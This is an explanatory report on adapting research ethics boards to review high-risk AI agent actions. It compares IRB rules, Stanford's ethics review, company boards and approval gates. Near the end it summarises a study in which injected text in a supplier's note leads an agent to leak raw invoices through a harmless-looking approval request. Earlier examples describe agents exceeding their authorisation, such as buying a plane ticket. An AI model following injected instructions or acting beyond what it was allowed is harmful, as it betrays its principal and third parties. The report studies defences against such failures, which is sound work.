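# Independent review of high-risk actions by AI agents, on the model of research ethics boards

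## Research ethics boards and the idea of applying them to AI agents

A research ethics board is a committee that must approve research on people before it begins. In the United States it is called an institutional review board, or IRB, and in Britain a research ethics committee. Its members read the researcher's plan, weigh the risks to participants, and approve the study, ask for changes or refuse it. Researchers can argue with the board's decision but cannot overrule it.

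AI companies now sell agents that book flights, edit shared files and send messages on a user's behalf. Some of these actions could cause serious or irreversible harm, sometimes to people who have never used the system. One response would be to set up a review board, modeled on research ethics boards and with no stake in the outcome, to approve or refuse an agent's high-risk actions before it takes them. Committees already review AI research, and some software pauses an agent until somebody approves its next step, but nobody appears to have published a complete design that combines the two.

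### Agents, principals and third parties

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks, with effects outside the conversation. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026), a law review article, contrasts agents with language models that only produce text or images on request, because agents can plan and execute complex tasks "with only limited human involvement". OpenAI's first agent, released in January 2025, could order groceries or book a flight by typing, clicking and scrolling in a web browser. The principal is the person or organisation for whom the agent acts and whose instructions it follows. The terms "agent" and "principal" come from economics and from the law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others. Kolt uses that law only as a way to analyse AI agents, since the apparent consensus among lawyers is that a computer program cannot legally be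 an agent.

Suppose Maria asks an agent to move a family holiday to a cheaper week. The agent finds that it can get the lower fare only by cancelling the existing reservation, and does so. Her sister's seat was on the same reservation, and her sister cannot travel in the new week. Maria is the principal, and her sister is a third party, meaning someone other than the principal who is affected by the agent's action. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) includes the cancelled travel of another passenger among its examples, along with a code change that alters a colleague's work and a message sent in an employee's name.

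An approval gate is a point at which software holds an agent's action until someone or something approves it. In Maria's case, it might be a message with a button to approve cancelling the reservation for four passengers. Such a gate is possible because the AI model reaches the airline only through the software around it, which can block a command. Shi and DiFranzo point out that a checkpoint placed after the payment or the message "records consent too late". They also examined 63 public papers and documents about agents and found that 40 clearly showed how the agent uses tools, while only 6 clearly showed where a checkpoint sits. They chose the sample for its detail, so it does not represent the field, and it covers only what developers publish, which may be less than what they build.

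Even a well-placed approval step does not settle who should give the approval. In the example, Maria gives it, and she is also the one who saves money.

### How a research ethics board works

American boards work under the Common Rule, a policy that federal agencies share. It covers research with human subjects that the agencies conduct, support or regulate. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) version is Part 46 of Title 45 of the Code of Federal Regulations (45 CFR 46).

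HHS's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) requires each board to have at least five members of varied backgrounds. At least one must be mainly concerned with science and at least one mainly with something else. At least one must have no other affiliation with the institution and no close relative who has one. The text doesn't bar one person from filling two of these places, so a local schoolteacher could count as both the non-scientist and the outsider, and a board of five could include four of the institution's own employees. A member with a conflicting interest in a study may supply information about it but may not take part in the review. Invited experts may advise but not vote.

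A majority of the members, including a non-scientist, must attend a full meeting, and a majority of those present must vote in favour. Two votes can therefore be enough on a board of five if only three members attend.

The board can approve a study, require changes before approving it, or refuse. If it refuses, it must give its reasons in writing and let the researcher respond. After the work begins, the board continues to review the studies that needed a full meeting, in most cases at least once a year, and it can send someone to observe. It can suspend or end its approval if a researcher does not follow its requirements or if subjects suffer unexpected serious harm. A researcher who wants to change the study midway must get the board's approval first, unless the change is necessary to remove an immediate hazard to a subject.

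The provision most relevant to AI agents is that officials of an institution may review and stop a study that the board has approved, but may not approve one that the board has not. eCFR's *Review by institution* shows that the Food and Drug Administration's parallel rule has the same provision. Even a university that expects a large grant from a study, and so has a strong reason to want it approved, cannot overrule the board's refusal.

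These rules grew out of the scandal over the Public Health Service's syphilis study at Tuskegee, Alabama, in which government researchers followed hundreds of Black men with the disease for forty years and withheld treatment. The press exposed the study in 1972. In 1974 Congress set up a national commission on the protection of human subjects, and the commission's Belmont Report of April 1979 set out the ethical principles that the Common Rule still refers to. In June 1991 (*IRB membership*, 2012), 15 other agencies joined HHS in adopting identical rules (AmeriCorps, 2022). HHS revised its version in 2017, and AmeriCorps (2022) proposed to adopt the revision.

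*Institutional Review Boards* (2023), a report by GAO, the audit office of Congress, counts about 2,300 research ethics boards in the United States, run by some 1,800 organisations and mostly based at universities. GAO also found that the two agencies that inspect the boards had never assessed how well they protect people. Anyone who cites the boards as a model for reviewing AI agents is therefore relying on a long-established design whose effectiveness those agencies had not measured.

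### The argument for copying them

A researcher gains results, publications and grants from a study, while its subjects bear the risks. The case for a review board for AI agents rests on the same division between those who benefit and those who may be harmed, as when Maria gets the cheaper holiday and her sister loses the seat. Economists call such harm to outsiders a negative externality, and Kolt expects widespread use of agents to produce many such externalities.

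Much work on AI safety aims at agents that reliably do what their users want. Kolt regards this as insufficient, because people's goals conflict and a reliable agent would also serve a user who means harm. The legal duty of loyalty does not protect the sister either, because the agent owes it to Maria, its principal, and might cancel the reservation while being perfectly loyal to her.

The principal may also not understand what she is approving. An agent often has information that its principal lacks, and Kolt adds that it may work too fast and at too large a scale to supervise, or take a route that no person would have thought of. He borrows the example of a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail platform within a few months. The instruction doesn't specify which selling methods are acceptable or when the agent should stop and ask. If the agent then asks to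 contact two thousand past customers and the user agrees, she is approving one step of a plan she has probably not read.

*Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a workshop of 30 experts held in Valencia in March 2026, sets a demanding standard for human oversight. The overseer needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge to understand the situation, the authority to act, and procedures for escalating a case or correcting a mistake. Maria's button gives her the power to intervene, and she has authority over her own seat, but she may well lack the knowledge. Jenkins and colleagues warn that a supervisor may see only the final output when the event that mattered took place earlier, in a tool call or a delegated subtask, and that a confident account from the agent encourages people to go along with it. Asking for her approval more often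 would not help much, because Shi and DiFranzo expect constant requests to produce fatigue and superficial consent. They would concentrate human attention on changes that are hard to reverse, cases of high uncertainty, and actions that affect people other than the one who delegated the task.

*Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy* (Singh, 2022) describes an agent that posts a picture of its user, Alice, with her friends. Alice can consent for herself but not for her friends, so the agent must get their consent in some other way. Singh argues that, ideally, anyone whom an action harms or might harm should consent to it. This is too strict as a rule for every action, since a shopkeeper does not need to consent to losing a sale to a cheaper rival. But it does show that a principal's approval, however careful and well informed, cannot replace the consent of other people the action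 might harm.

One objection to such review is that people have always hired brokers, lawyers and contractors without asking a committee, and have left any damage to the courts. That arrangement is tolerable partly because human agents have something to lose. A contractor who fears a lawsuit or the loss of a licence has his own reason to refuse a harmful instruction. Kolt argues that this protection is weak with AI agents, because fines and prison do not deter software that does not by default value money or freedom. The people behind the software can still be held liable, and Kolt wants the law to divide liability among those who design, operate and use agents. He also calls for more visibility into how agents operate and for agents that serve a wider set of interests than their users', but he does not propose a review board.

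Liability applies only after harm has occurred, so the case for requiring approval beforehand depends on how hard the harm is to undo. The case is weak for a cancelled holiday, where a refund and an apology are mostly enough. It is much stronger for an action that wipes the only copy of a hospital's records or publishes somebody's medical history.

### Where the comparison fails

Research moves more slowly than an AI agent does. Researchers plan a study over months and write the plan down before anyone enrols, so a board can review all of it. Federally supported research that the rule covers may not begin until the institution has certified the board's approval. An agent plans as it goes, changes the plan when a step fails, and can finish an action in seconds. Jenkins and colleagues note that it may act faster than a person could review. Waiting also causes a problem for agents that it seldom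 causes in a laboratory, because people use agents to avoid supervising each step. If a committee took a day to review Maria's flights, the cheap fare might be gone.

A study also has identified participants, and the researcher must normally obtain their informed consent in addition to the board's approval. An agent's action, however, may affect people who are strangers to everyone involved and who may never learn that an agent was the cause. Shi and DiFranzo describe an operator who holds a complete technical record of an action while the person affected has no notice of it and no way to get it corrected. Since such people can rarely consent, a review board would have to protect them without the added safeguard that consent provides in research.

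Research boards are a poor model for protecting people outside a study, because their approval criteria concern the subjects. *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* (2022), by SACHRP, the committee that advises HHS on research protections, gives the example of visitors to a dormitory that is testing recycled wastewater. These visitors have not volunteered, and nobody asks for their consent. The committee found that the federal rules do not address such people, beyond a duty to report unanticipated problems and some provisions on pregnancy. In *Clinical trials' ethical liability*, a UW Newsroom article about the risks of trials to bystanders, a researcher named Shah explains that boards are charged only with protecting subjects and concludes that "no one is on the hook".

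Research review has long protected bystanders less than subjects. SACHRP recalls that the government eventually paid reparations to the Tuskegee men's infected partners and children, who had not been subjects of the study. Opinion has moved toward closing this gap. *Why IRBs should protect bystanders in human research* (2020), an article in the journal *Bioethics*, argues that boards are in the best position to signal to researchers and sponsors that bystanders need protection. SACHRP reports that many boards already consider risks to bystanders, and it recommends that they do so whenever those risks are greater than minimal. It also acknowledges the worry about "mission creep", that boards will take on work that other bodies do better. The research system therefore offers designers of review boards a tested way of taking a decision out of the hands of the person who gains from it, but much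 less experience of protecting outsiders.

Research also has an institution at its centre. A university gives the government a written assurance that it will follow the rules, and when several American institutions run a federally supported study together, they must usually rely on a single board. Maria has no such institution. The agent she uses may combine one company's model with another's software and a third party's plug-ins, which according to Jenkins and colleagues makes it hard to establish who controlled a given decision. Agents can also hand parts of a task to other agents. Before a review board could hear a case, somebody would have to decide whose board it was and who had the duty to bring the case.

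The biggest difference is the number of cases. Reliable caseload figures for research boards do not exist. GAO asked HHS in 2023 to check the accuracy of the protocol counts that boards report, and HHS was still working on it in December 2025. As an illustration, a board might review 300 protocols a year, while a company might run 10,000 agents that each take 100 actions a day, for a total of a million actions a day. If only one in a thousand were high-risk, the company would generate 1,000 cases a day, or 365,000 a year, about 1,200 times the board's caseload. All 2,300 American boards together, at 300 protocols each, could not keep up with two such companies. A review board for AI agents could examine individual actions only if something else had first picked out the very few that deserve it. It would have to approve whole classes of action in advance to cover the rest.

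## Proposals and existing schemes for outside review of AI

*Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) describes the published scheme closest to a review board for agents' individual actions. The scheme checks single irreversible actions against an independent source of facts, but it has no committee. A fuller proposal may exist, because much of the work on agents is only months old and circulates as preprints.

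Existing committees review research projects, AI products or new models, while approval gates apply to single actions. The schemes differ in who decides, when they decide, and whether the decision is binding.

### Committees that review research projects

People had been calling for AI review boards for years, but Jordan (2019) complained in *Designing an Artificial Intelligence Research Review Committee* that hardly any of them had said how such a board should work. Jordan, a scholar of public administration, compared three kinds of committee that American research institutions already run: IRBs, animal care committees and biosafety committees, which review work with recombinant DNA.

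She took the ideas of a short statement of principles, like the Belmont Report, and a public register of projects, like those for clinical trials, from IRBs. She also wanted AI experts to have the same standing as veterinarians on animal care committees, who hold real power.

Jordan thought the biosafety committee was the best model overall, because it judges research whose dangers nobody understands well. Its rules also leave less to the members' discretion. They sort organisms and toxins into four risk groups, and experiments into six levels of review. Experiments at the lowest level need no review, those in the middle need the local committee's approval, and those at the top also need approval from the director of the National Institutes of Health. She hoped that fixed categories would spare AI researchers the inconsistent demands that institutional review boards can make when nobody has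 specified what counts as risky.

Her version for AI keeps this structure. It sorts systems into four risk groups by how badly they could damage people's welfare or their ability to make their own decisions, and by whether a remedy is available. Software that adjusts a game to its player is in group 1, diagnostic software that leaves doctors worse at diagnosing without it is in group 2, and a superintelligence that can copy itself is in group 4. A local committee of at least seven people, one of them from outside the institution, would have to approve a group 2 project before it began. A federal committee would also review the riskiest projects. Classroom demonstrations on isolated systems would need no review.

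Jordan assigns one risk group to a whole system, which makes her scheme hard to apply to agents. Maria's travel agent would get a single rating, although comparing fares harms nobody and cancelling her sister's seat does. Jordan modelled the national tier on a federal committee that had held public hearings on individual projects that raised unusual concerns. NIH had already changed that committee's role in April 2019, six months before her paper appeared, making it a forum for wider discussion of science, safety and ethics. Jordan also doubted that one national commission could review every project, because the number might overwhelm it.

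Her committee was never set up, but Stanford University put a related idea into practice. In *ESR*, Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) describe the first year of the university's Ethics and Society Review (ESR). They set it up partly because federal rules bar IRBs from considering "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". Most AI research at Stanford also had no human subjects in the legal sense, so it went ahead without IRB review.

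The ESR has leverage because a large AI institute at Stanford releases grant money only after the review is complete. Researchers who apply for a grant must add a statement, usually a page or more, on the risks that their project poses to society, to particular groups and to the wider world, and on how they will reduce those risks. The institute first chooses on merit which proposals it wants to fund. At least two members of a faculty panel then read each of these and rate their concern from 1 to 5. The panel meets to discuss the most worrying proposals, and its chairs may ask the researchers to respond or change their plans.

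The review is compulsory, but the panel's verdict is only advisory because the institute kept the final decision. A researcher who disliked the process could also look for a grant elsewhere. Bernstein and colleagues rely on this option when they argue that the ESR does not threaten academic freedom.

In its first year, the ESR reviewed 41 proposals, 6 for large grants and 35 for small "seed" grants. The panel asked all 6 large projects and 10 of the small ones to respond to its concerns, and eventually supported all 41. When the panel asked a team planning to build AI tutors for schools whether the tutors would replace teachers, the team committed to designing them for use with a teacher in the room.

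Bernstein and colleagues then surveyed the lead researchers of the 35 small projects and heard back from 23 projects. Of those who answered, 58% felt the review had influenced the design of their research, and all were willing to submit a project again. But 37% of the researchers whom the panel had not asked for a response would do so only if the funder required it. Four of the 16 researchers interviewed could point to something concrete they had changed.

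These figures suggest that researchers will put up with review, but they are weaker evidence that review protects anyone. Bernstein and colleagues did not measure the researchers' attitudes beforehand, and a few applicants had chosen this grant because of the ethics review. The survey also covered only the people under review, who might well prefer a lenient panel, and this one supported every proposal. A better sign is that in 26 of the 35 small projects, panel members raised an ethical issue that the researchers had not mentioned. This supports having someone other than the principal review an agent's plans, though the Stanford panel had a written statement to read and could talk to the researchers.

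The forum post *What would an IRB-like policy for AI experiments look like* applies the IRB model to a different purpose, the review of experiments on AI systems that matter morally or strategically. The AI system has roughly the role of the patient in a medical trial, and the author does not think that approval must be mandatory.

### Committees that review products and models

A university can attach conditions to a grant, but a company that wants outside review has to give up some of its own power. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) divides the design of a company board into five questions: what the board is responsible for, what legal form it takes, who sits on it, how it decides and whether its decisions bind the company, and what resources it has. The board could review each new model before release, much as an IRB reviews a study but with attention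 to safety in general.

Whether a board's decisions bind the company depends largely on the board's legal form. If the members are the company's own employees, senior managers can ignore the board or disband it. An outside board can have a contract that obliges the company to follow its decisions and sets a penalty for breach. Even then, the company could accept the penalty, and the contract might let the company's directors override the board. Schuett and colleagues expect few companies to make such a strong commitment. A board with no legal power can still publish its objections, or its members can resign in protest, as nine of the eleven members of one company's board did in 2022.

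An IRB's refusal is stronger than any of these arrangements because university officials cannot overrule it. A company board based on a contract would depend on the company's willingness to sign it, and probably to renew it.

When Schuett and colleagues wrote, they knew of only one ethics board with binding powers, Meta's Oversight Board, which can overturn Meta's decisions about content on Facebook and Instagram. Meta pays for it through a separate trust, with a budget of about $20 million a year for 22 members. It is relevant here because it rules on single decisions, such as whether a post should stay up. It manages the volume by choosing its cases, and it hears them after Meta has acted. Review after the fact is tolerable for posts, since Meta can usually restore one it wrongly removed, but it would be useless if an agent had already wiped a hospital's only copy of its records. The board's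 bylaws also require at least two days' notice for a remote meeting, except in an imminent emergency, and an agent in the middle of a booking could not wait that long.

IEEE Innovation at Work's *How Institutional Review Boards Can Reduce AI Risks* recommends consulting a company review board before development begins and appointing at least one outside expert, but it leaves each company to decide how much authority the board has. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, researchers at Stanford have proposed an independent review board to develop shared norms for releasing foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which many products run. These norms would apply when a developer releases a model, long before an agent uses it to take an action such as cancelling a flight.

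Between July and September 2023, Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort interviewed 17 people who worked with AI or data science in companies, government, universities and nonprofits for *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2024). Eight of them worked with an algorithm review board, a committee that oversees how an organisation develops and uses its algorithms. Four of these boards were in health care, two in finance, one in government and one at a technology company. Of the nine interviewees without a board, seven thought one would be promising.

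Five of the eight boards could stop a project, and they decided by majority or unanimous vote, by consensus, or through their chairs. The other three had no power to decide. One of those three, at a government body, was the only board whose listed members included representatives of industry and nonprofit organisations.

The five boards with power seem to contradict Schuett and colleagues, who could name only Meta's. The difference is probably in the source of the power. A hospital or bank can forbid its staff to put anything into use without the committee's approval, which makes the committee's decision final for developers. But management grants this authority and can take it back. Such a board could stop a reckless employee from releasing an AI agent, but it would be much weaker if the organisation itself stood to gain from what the agent did.

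The speed of review varied as much as the reviewers' power. A finance interviewee described almost instant approval for low-risk models and two weeks to a month for complex ones. In health care, a tool that worked with electronic health records could take more than a year to get full approval, with several checkpoints of three to seven weeks each.

It is unclear whether the boards prevent harm. Nearly all the people Hadley and colleagues interviewed struggled to define success. Some organisations counted reviews and approvals, one counted the problems that reviewers had caught before release, and one treated a lack of public failures as success. No interviewee could name a threshold that a good board should meet. Thirteen of the 17 saw a tension between responsible AI and profit, and a few thought that review roles would be vulnerable in an economic downturn. The sample cannot be used to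 estimate how common such boards are, because Hadley and colleagues sought out people likely to have practical experience of this work.

Approving an algorithm resembles a standing approval, which a reviewer gives once, in advance, for a defined class of actions under stated limits. This suits software with a fixed job, such as a bank's loan-scoring model, because a board can examine the job once and check on it later. An agent with a web browser and a payment card does whatever its user asks for next, so approving the agent as a product gives little assurance about any particular purchase or cancellation. Monitoring after release is hard even for ordinary algorithms, and seven of the interviewees named it as a challenge.

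Four of the 17 also had one official with the power to approve algorithms. Interviewees liked the speed and clear responsibility of this arrangement but worried about conflicts of interest and the limits of one person's knowledge. Approval gates for agents raise the same worries because they also usually depend on one person.

### Gates that review single actions

In 2023, when its best model could complete only a limited range of real-world tasks, OpenAI published *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues. The paper proposed seven practices, one of which was to limit what an agent can do and require approval. It also divided responsibility among the developer of the model, the deployer who builds and runs a system on top of it, and the user.

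Shavit and colleagues give the example of a user outside Japan who asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get a refund. They list four parties who could have prevented this. The developer could have made the model more reliable, the deployer could have blocked it from acting without explicit approval, the user could have refused to let it buy things, and the airline could have required human consent for purchases. Because each party can blame the others, Shavit and colleagues argue that at least one person or organisation should be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm that an agent causes.

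The loss in this example falls on the user, so asking the user is a sensible safeguard. A user who wanted cream cheese would refuse a request to approve a plane ticket. The same safeguard would do much less for Maria's sister, because it would ask Maria. Even the airline's check, which Maria would not control, would probably ask the person making the booking, so it would protect the sister only if the airline asked her as well.

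Since then agents have become ordinary products, and guidance about them now routinely includes human oversight. A scientific exchange on AI safety that Singapore organised in May 2026 led to a list of ten principles for managing the risks of agents. They include human oversight, least privilege (giving an agent only the access it needs) and interruptibility (the ability to stop it). The participants acknowledged that the evidence for the principles varies considerably. They also warned that leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, so human operators may struggle to verify the oversight. In some coding agents, for instance, another AI model now approves the agent's actions.

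People easily agree on a principle of human oversight partly because it doesn't specify the overseer, who might be the user, the user's employer or the company that runs the agent. Any of them can catch an agent that has misunderstood its instructions, as in the cheesecake case. But all three benefit when the agent finishes the job, so none of them is as disinterested as the members of a research ethics board.

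*Governing Actions, Not Agents* proposes a scheme for actions that are correct only if certain facts hold, for example that somebody has checked for a drug interaction, that a software build has passed its tests, or that a licence is valid. The AI agent's own software does not consult the outside systems that hold this information. The scheme therefore places the control at the point where an agent is about to cause an irreversible effect, and requires an independent, authoritative source to attest to the relevant fact. It leaves the agent's reasoning and planning alone. A working demonstration has been public since May 2026. Other preprints from the same year develop similar ideas, including removing the agent's power to execute actions altogether.

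An outside source of this kind has no reason to favour the principal, unlike an ordinary approval gate. But it can only confirm facts. A pharmacy's records could show that someone had checked two drugs against each other, and an airline's records could show that the fourth seat on Maria's booking belonged to another adult. Whether the saving justified cancelling that seat is a question of judgement, the kind that research ethics boards exist to answer. The airline's answer could still help a reviewer by flagging that the action affected a third party who had not agreed to it.

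Timing is a problem for any reviewer of single actions. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (September 2026) examines the conditions under which a high-risk action, such as a payment or a change to a live computer system, may gain the authority to take effect. An agent assembles such an action in stages, and the situation can change between approval and execution. The evidence may expire, a new policy may replace the old one, or the agent may change the action after it is approved. For example, a reviewer might approve a cancellation with a full refund, but the refund period might end before the agent acts.

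When Maria approves an action with a button on her phone, such changes have only a few seconds to happen. A committee that took a week would leave far more time for them, and would have to say how long its approval lasted and which changes would cancel it.

### The schemes compared

Most of the committees are somewhat separate from the people whose work they judge, although many of their members have the same employer as those people. Except for Meta's board, the committees review projects, products or models. The gates stop individual actions just before they happen, but the principal is usually the one who responds to the request for approval. The only exception is the outside source of facts, which does not judge whether an action is harmful.

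| Scheme | What it reviews | Who decides | When | Does the decision bind? | Independence from those who gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan's proposed committee | A research project | A local committee, with a federal one above it | Before the project starts | Yes, as designed | Partial: at least one member from outside the institution |
| Stanford's ESR (Bernstein and colleagues) | A research proposal | A faculty panel advises and the funder decides | Before the funder releases the grant | No, though researchers cannot skip the review | Separate from the research team, but at the same university |
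| Outside company board (Schuett and colleagues) | Model releases, among other things | Members whom the company does not employ | Before release | Only if a contract makes it binding | Fairly high, depending on appointments and funding |
| Meta's Oversight Board | Single decisions about content | Board members | After Meta has acted | Yes | Fairly high, though Meta funds the trust behind it |
| Algorithm review boards (Hadley and colleagues) | Algorithms and AI tools | Mostly the organisation's own staff | During development or before release | At five of the eight | Low when the organisation itself gains |
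| Approval gate (Shavit and colleagues) | A single action | Usually the user | Just before the action | Yes, the software waits | None: the user is the principal |
| Outside attestation (*Governing Actions, Not Agents*) | A single irreversible action | An independent source of facts | Just before the action | Yes, as designed | High, but it confirms facts only |

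## What is submitted and what the board must decide

In an invented case, a town's water utility has an AI agent that plans maintenance. A valve on one water main no longer closes fully, and the agent proposes to shut the main for a day so that a crew can replace the valve. This would cut off water to 420 homes. Three of them belong to people with kidney failure who clean their blood at home with a haemodialysis machine. According to CDC's *Water Use in Dialysis*, such a patient can be exposed to 300 to 600 litres of water in an average week, far more than most people could store in a kitchen. The utility is the principal, the residents are third parties, and a review board must decide whether the agent may go ahead.

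### Authority and acceptable risk

Whoever approves an action at an approval gate decides both whether the principal has authorised it and whether its risk to other people is acceptable.

Most technical work on agents' permissions concerns authorisation. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) reviewed 89 sources and argued that a system must establish whose authority an agent is using, for what task and within what limits. A valid password is not enough to establish this. In *Runtime Control for AI Agents*, Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues (2026) give the example of a junior underwriter who approves insurance for a property worth $8.2 million. The software gives him access, but the company's rules reserve the decision for a senior colleague.

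If the utility's operations manager has the standing to order a closure and signs the agent's request, the closure is fully authorised, but nobody has yet asked what will happen to the three patients. Conversely, if an office agent orders the wrong paper without permission, the employer has a complaint, but no outsider is at risk and a review board has no reason to get involved.

A board could require proof of authority before it hears a case, then decide only about the risk to others. The research rules already separate the two decisions, since a university may block a study that its board has approved. Similarly, a review board's approval would allow the utility to close the main but not require it to.

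### The contents of the file

No standard form exists for submitting an agent's action, but existing guidance suggests what a submission should include. The MRCT Center's *Framework for Review of Clinical Research Involving AI* (2025) advises research boards to find out what an AI system is for, whether anyone has analysed its risks, who will check its outputs and how the researchers will monitor it. In *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), Nannini, Smith and colleagues argue that an agent provider's first legal duty is to list the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected persons. Surapani and colleagues want an approval request to include the sources that influenced the agent, and to let the reviewer narrow or edit the action as well as accept or refuse it.

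For the water main, a file built from these elements might look like this:

| Entry | The proposed closure (invented) |
|---|---|
| Action and purpose | Close valves 12 and 14 from 8 a.m. on Tuesday to 8 a.m. on Wednesday, so that a crew can replace valve 13 between them |
| People at risk | Residents of 420 homes, including three home haemodialysis patients |
| Worst plausible outcome | A patient misses treatment, or uses contaminated water once the supply returns, and dies |
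| Whether it can be undone | The crew can restore water within minutes until it cuts out the old valve, and then not for about six hours; nobody can undo a death |
| Alternatives considered | A temporary bypass pipe, a shorter closure, or waiting for other work planned on the same main |
| Monitoring and stopping | Pressure readings, a staffed phone line, a call to each patient before and after, and a duty engineer who can halt the work |

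A file that covered only the 24 hours of the closure would miss the danger that remains after the water comes back, and could therefore understate the worst outcome. The FDA, the US regulator of medical devices, warned dialysis clinics recovering from an outage not to treat patients with water from their purification systems until they had checked those systems.

The entry on undoing the action needs the same care. Shi and DiFranzo found a clear account of recovery in only two of their 63 documents. They do not count an agent's ability to retry a failed step, because retrying does not help someone the first attempt has already harmed. For the water main, the important detail is when the crew cuts out the old valve. Until then, the duty engineer can protect the patients by stopping the work, but stopping it later would leave them without water for longer.

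If a submission lists alternatives, the board can attach conditions to its approval rather than only approve or refuse. EPA's *A Critical Connection* (2022) describes a Virginia hospital that worked with its water utility to install a connection and pump for trucked-in water, and two meters so that supply could continue during repairs. A review board might approve the closure on condition that the utility lays a bypass pipe to the three homes or arranges treatment elsewhere for the day.

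### Adapting the research criteria

To approve a study, a research board must find that it meets every criterion in 45 CFR 46.111 (full text in eCFR). Nobody appears to have rewritten these criteria for the actions of AI agents, though most have a recognisable counterpart there.

The first requirement, that researchers minimise the risks to subjects, carries over almost unchanged. The rule requires sound research design and, where appropriate, the use of procedures that the subjects are already undergoing for diagnosis or treatment. A researcher who needs blood can often use some that a doctor was going to take anyway. Likewise, the utility could replace the valve during a closure that it already needs for other work, so the patients lose water once instead of twice.

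The second criterion, that risks are reasonable in relation to benefits, needs more change. Research boards count benefits to the subjects and the importance of the knowledge, but not gains to the researcher, such as a promotion. If a board reviewing an agent's action ignored the principal's gains in the same way, the closure could still pass, because a main with a working valve is safer for everyone it serves, but Maria's cancellation of her sister's seat would fail, because only Maria benefits.

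That result seems right for serious harm, but it would be too strict for small losses, since ordinary trade often leaves somebody slightly worse off. A board could compromise by letting the principal's own gain outweigh minor harms that money can repair, but not serious harm to people who have not agreed to it. That line is debatable, and the board would have to defend it.

Research boards must also leave aside a study's long-range effects, and a board reviewing AI agents' actions could adopt a similar limit. It would consider how the closure affects the patients, including after the water returns, but not whether utilities should use AI agents at all.

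The third criterion requires researchers to select their subjects equitably. The utility doesn't select who loses water, because that depends on the position of the valve, but it does choose the day, the route of any bypass and the order of its repairs. Over several years, those choices could leave one neighbourhood with most of the closures. A review board would therefore look at how the agent's actions distribute harm, and would need records of earlier actions.

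Fair treatment can also require treating people differently. *Life support water*, a page from the Australian utility Altogether, tells home haemodialysis customers that the utility announces planned interruptions to them in the same way as to all its customers. That is enough for most households, but a dialysis patient may need to book a place at a clinic. The research rule requires extra safeguards for subjects who are vulnerable to coercion or undue influence. When a board reviews an agent's action, it should also require additional safeguards for people whom the action could hurt unusually badly.

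Consent is the hardest criterion to transfer. People can decline to join a study, but a household cannot opt out of a closure on its street. If each of the 420 had a veto, one refusal could leave the whole town with a faulty valve. Notice is a more realistic requirement for most of them. In California, for example, Daly City's *Shutdown Notices* promises residents at least 48 hours' warning of scheduled work. For the three patients, the board could require the utility to reach each one, agree on an arrangement for treatment and record the answer. An unanswered message would not count as agreement.

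Monitoring is needed here as it is in research, but it must be faster, and whoever does it must have the power to stop the action. The research rule requires, where appropriate, adequate provision for monitoring the data to keep subjects safe. In a long trial, a committee might review results every few months. The closure lasts one day, so somebody must watch the pressure readings and answer the phone while it is under way.

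The last criterion, privacy, complicates the review itself. The utility needs to know which homes have dialysis patients, who may not want to share that medical information with the utility's agent or a board. A dialysis clinic could receive the list of streets, contact its own patients and tell the board only how many there are and whether each has an alternative. Shi and DiFranzo warn more generally that more detailed records of what agents do can widen surveillance without making it easier for the people affected to get a mistake corrected.

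Section 46.111 does not mention reversibility, although boards can consider it when they weigh risks. A version for AI agents should include it explicitly, because the case for requiring approval in advance depends largely on the risk of irreparable harm.

### Risks that the principal alone would bear

Suppose Maria tells her agent to put all her savings into the shares of one company. It may be a terrible idea, but the money is hers, and a board of strangers has no obvious right to overrule her. The board would know less than she does about her plans and her tolerance for risk, and she would be the one harmed if it wrongly stopped her.

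Research boards exist to protect other people from the researcher's choices, and Maria's counterpart in research is the researcher. Boards can refuse a study that informed adults are eager to join, because the risks must be reasonable even when the subjects consent. But those adults are subjects, not the people running the study, so this power is a poor precedent for overruling Maria. Limiting a review board to risks that fall on third parties therefore stays closer to the research model than giving it a general power over principals would.

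Maria still has protection under this limit. If she had asked the agent only to look into the shares and it bought them, it would have acted without authority, and the right safeguard is to ask her to confirm the purchase first. Shi and DiFranzo's reasons for a checkpoint include that an action is hard to reverse, whoever bears the loss, and that it affects other people. Either may justify a pause, but only a risk to others needs a reviewer whom the principal cannot overrule.

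In practice the boundary between the principal and third parties is less clear. Maria's savings may also be her husband's, or the money that feeds her children. When the principal is an organisation, its employees are not the principal, so the crew in the trench would count as third parties. Almost any action affects somebody, so the board also needs a threshold of seriousness. A reasonable remit would be actions that could cause serious or irreversible harm to a person who did not choose them.

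A patient might also accept the risk. If one of the three is properly informed and happy to have her treatment a day early at a clinic, the board has little reason to object on her behalf. It should still check that the utility offered her a real choice, since she has little choice if the only alternative to the clinic is going without treatment.

### Why the board should review plans

The water main in the invented case receives water from both ends, so closing either valve 12 or valve 14 alone cuts off nobody. A reviewer who saw the two orders an hour apart could reasonably approve each of them without learning that closing both valves would cut off the street's 420 homes.

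*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem with a different example. A user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Malicious text in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a report and then ask permission to send it. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so the request appears harmless.

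They also tested what a reviewer should see. Eighty unpaid volunteers, recruited through social media, each judged twelve requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. Those who saw an ordinary approval prompt approved 55.0% of the bad requests. Those who also saw the exact details of the action approved 43.3%, and those who saw the original instructions and a full log as well approved 32.5%. The last group saw the same facts as the log, but with the relevant steps joined into one statement of the consequence, and approved 24.2%.

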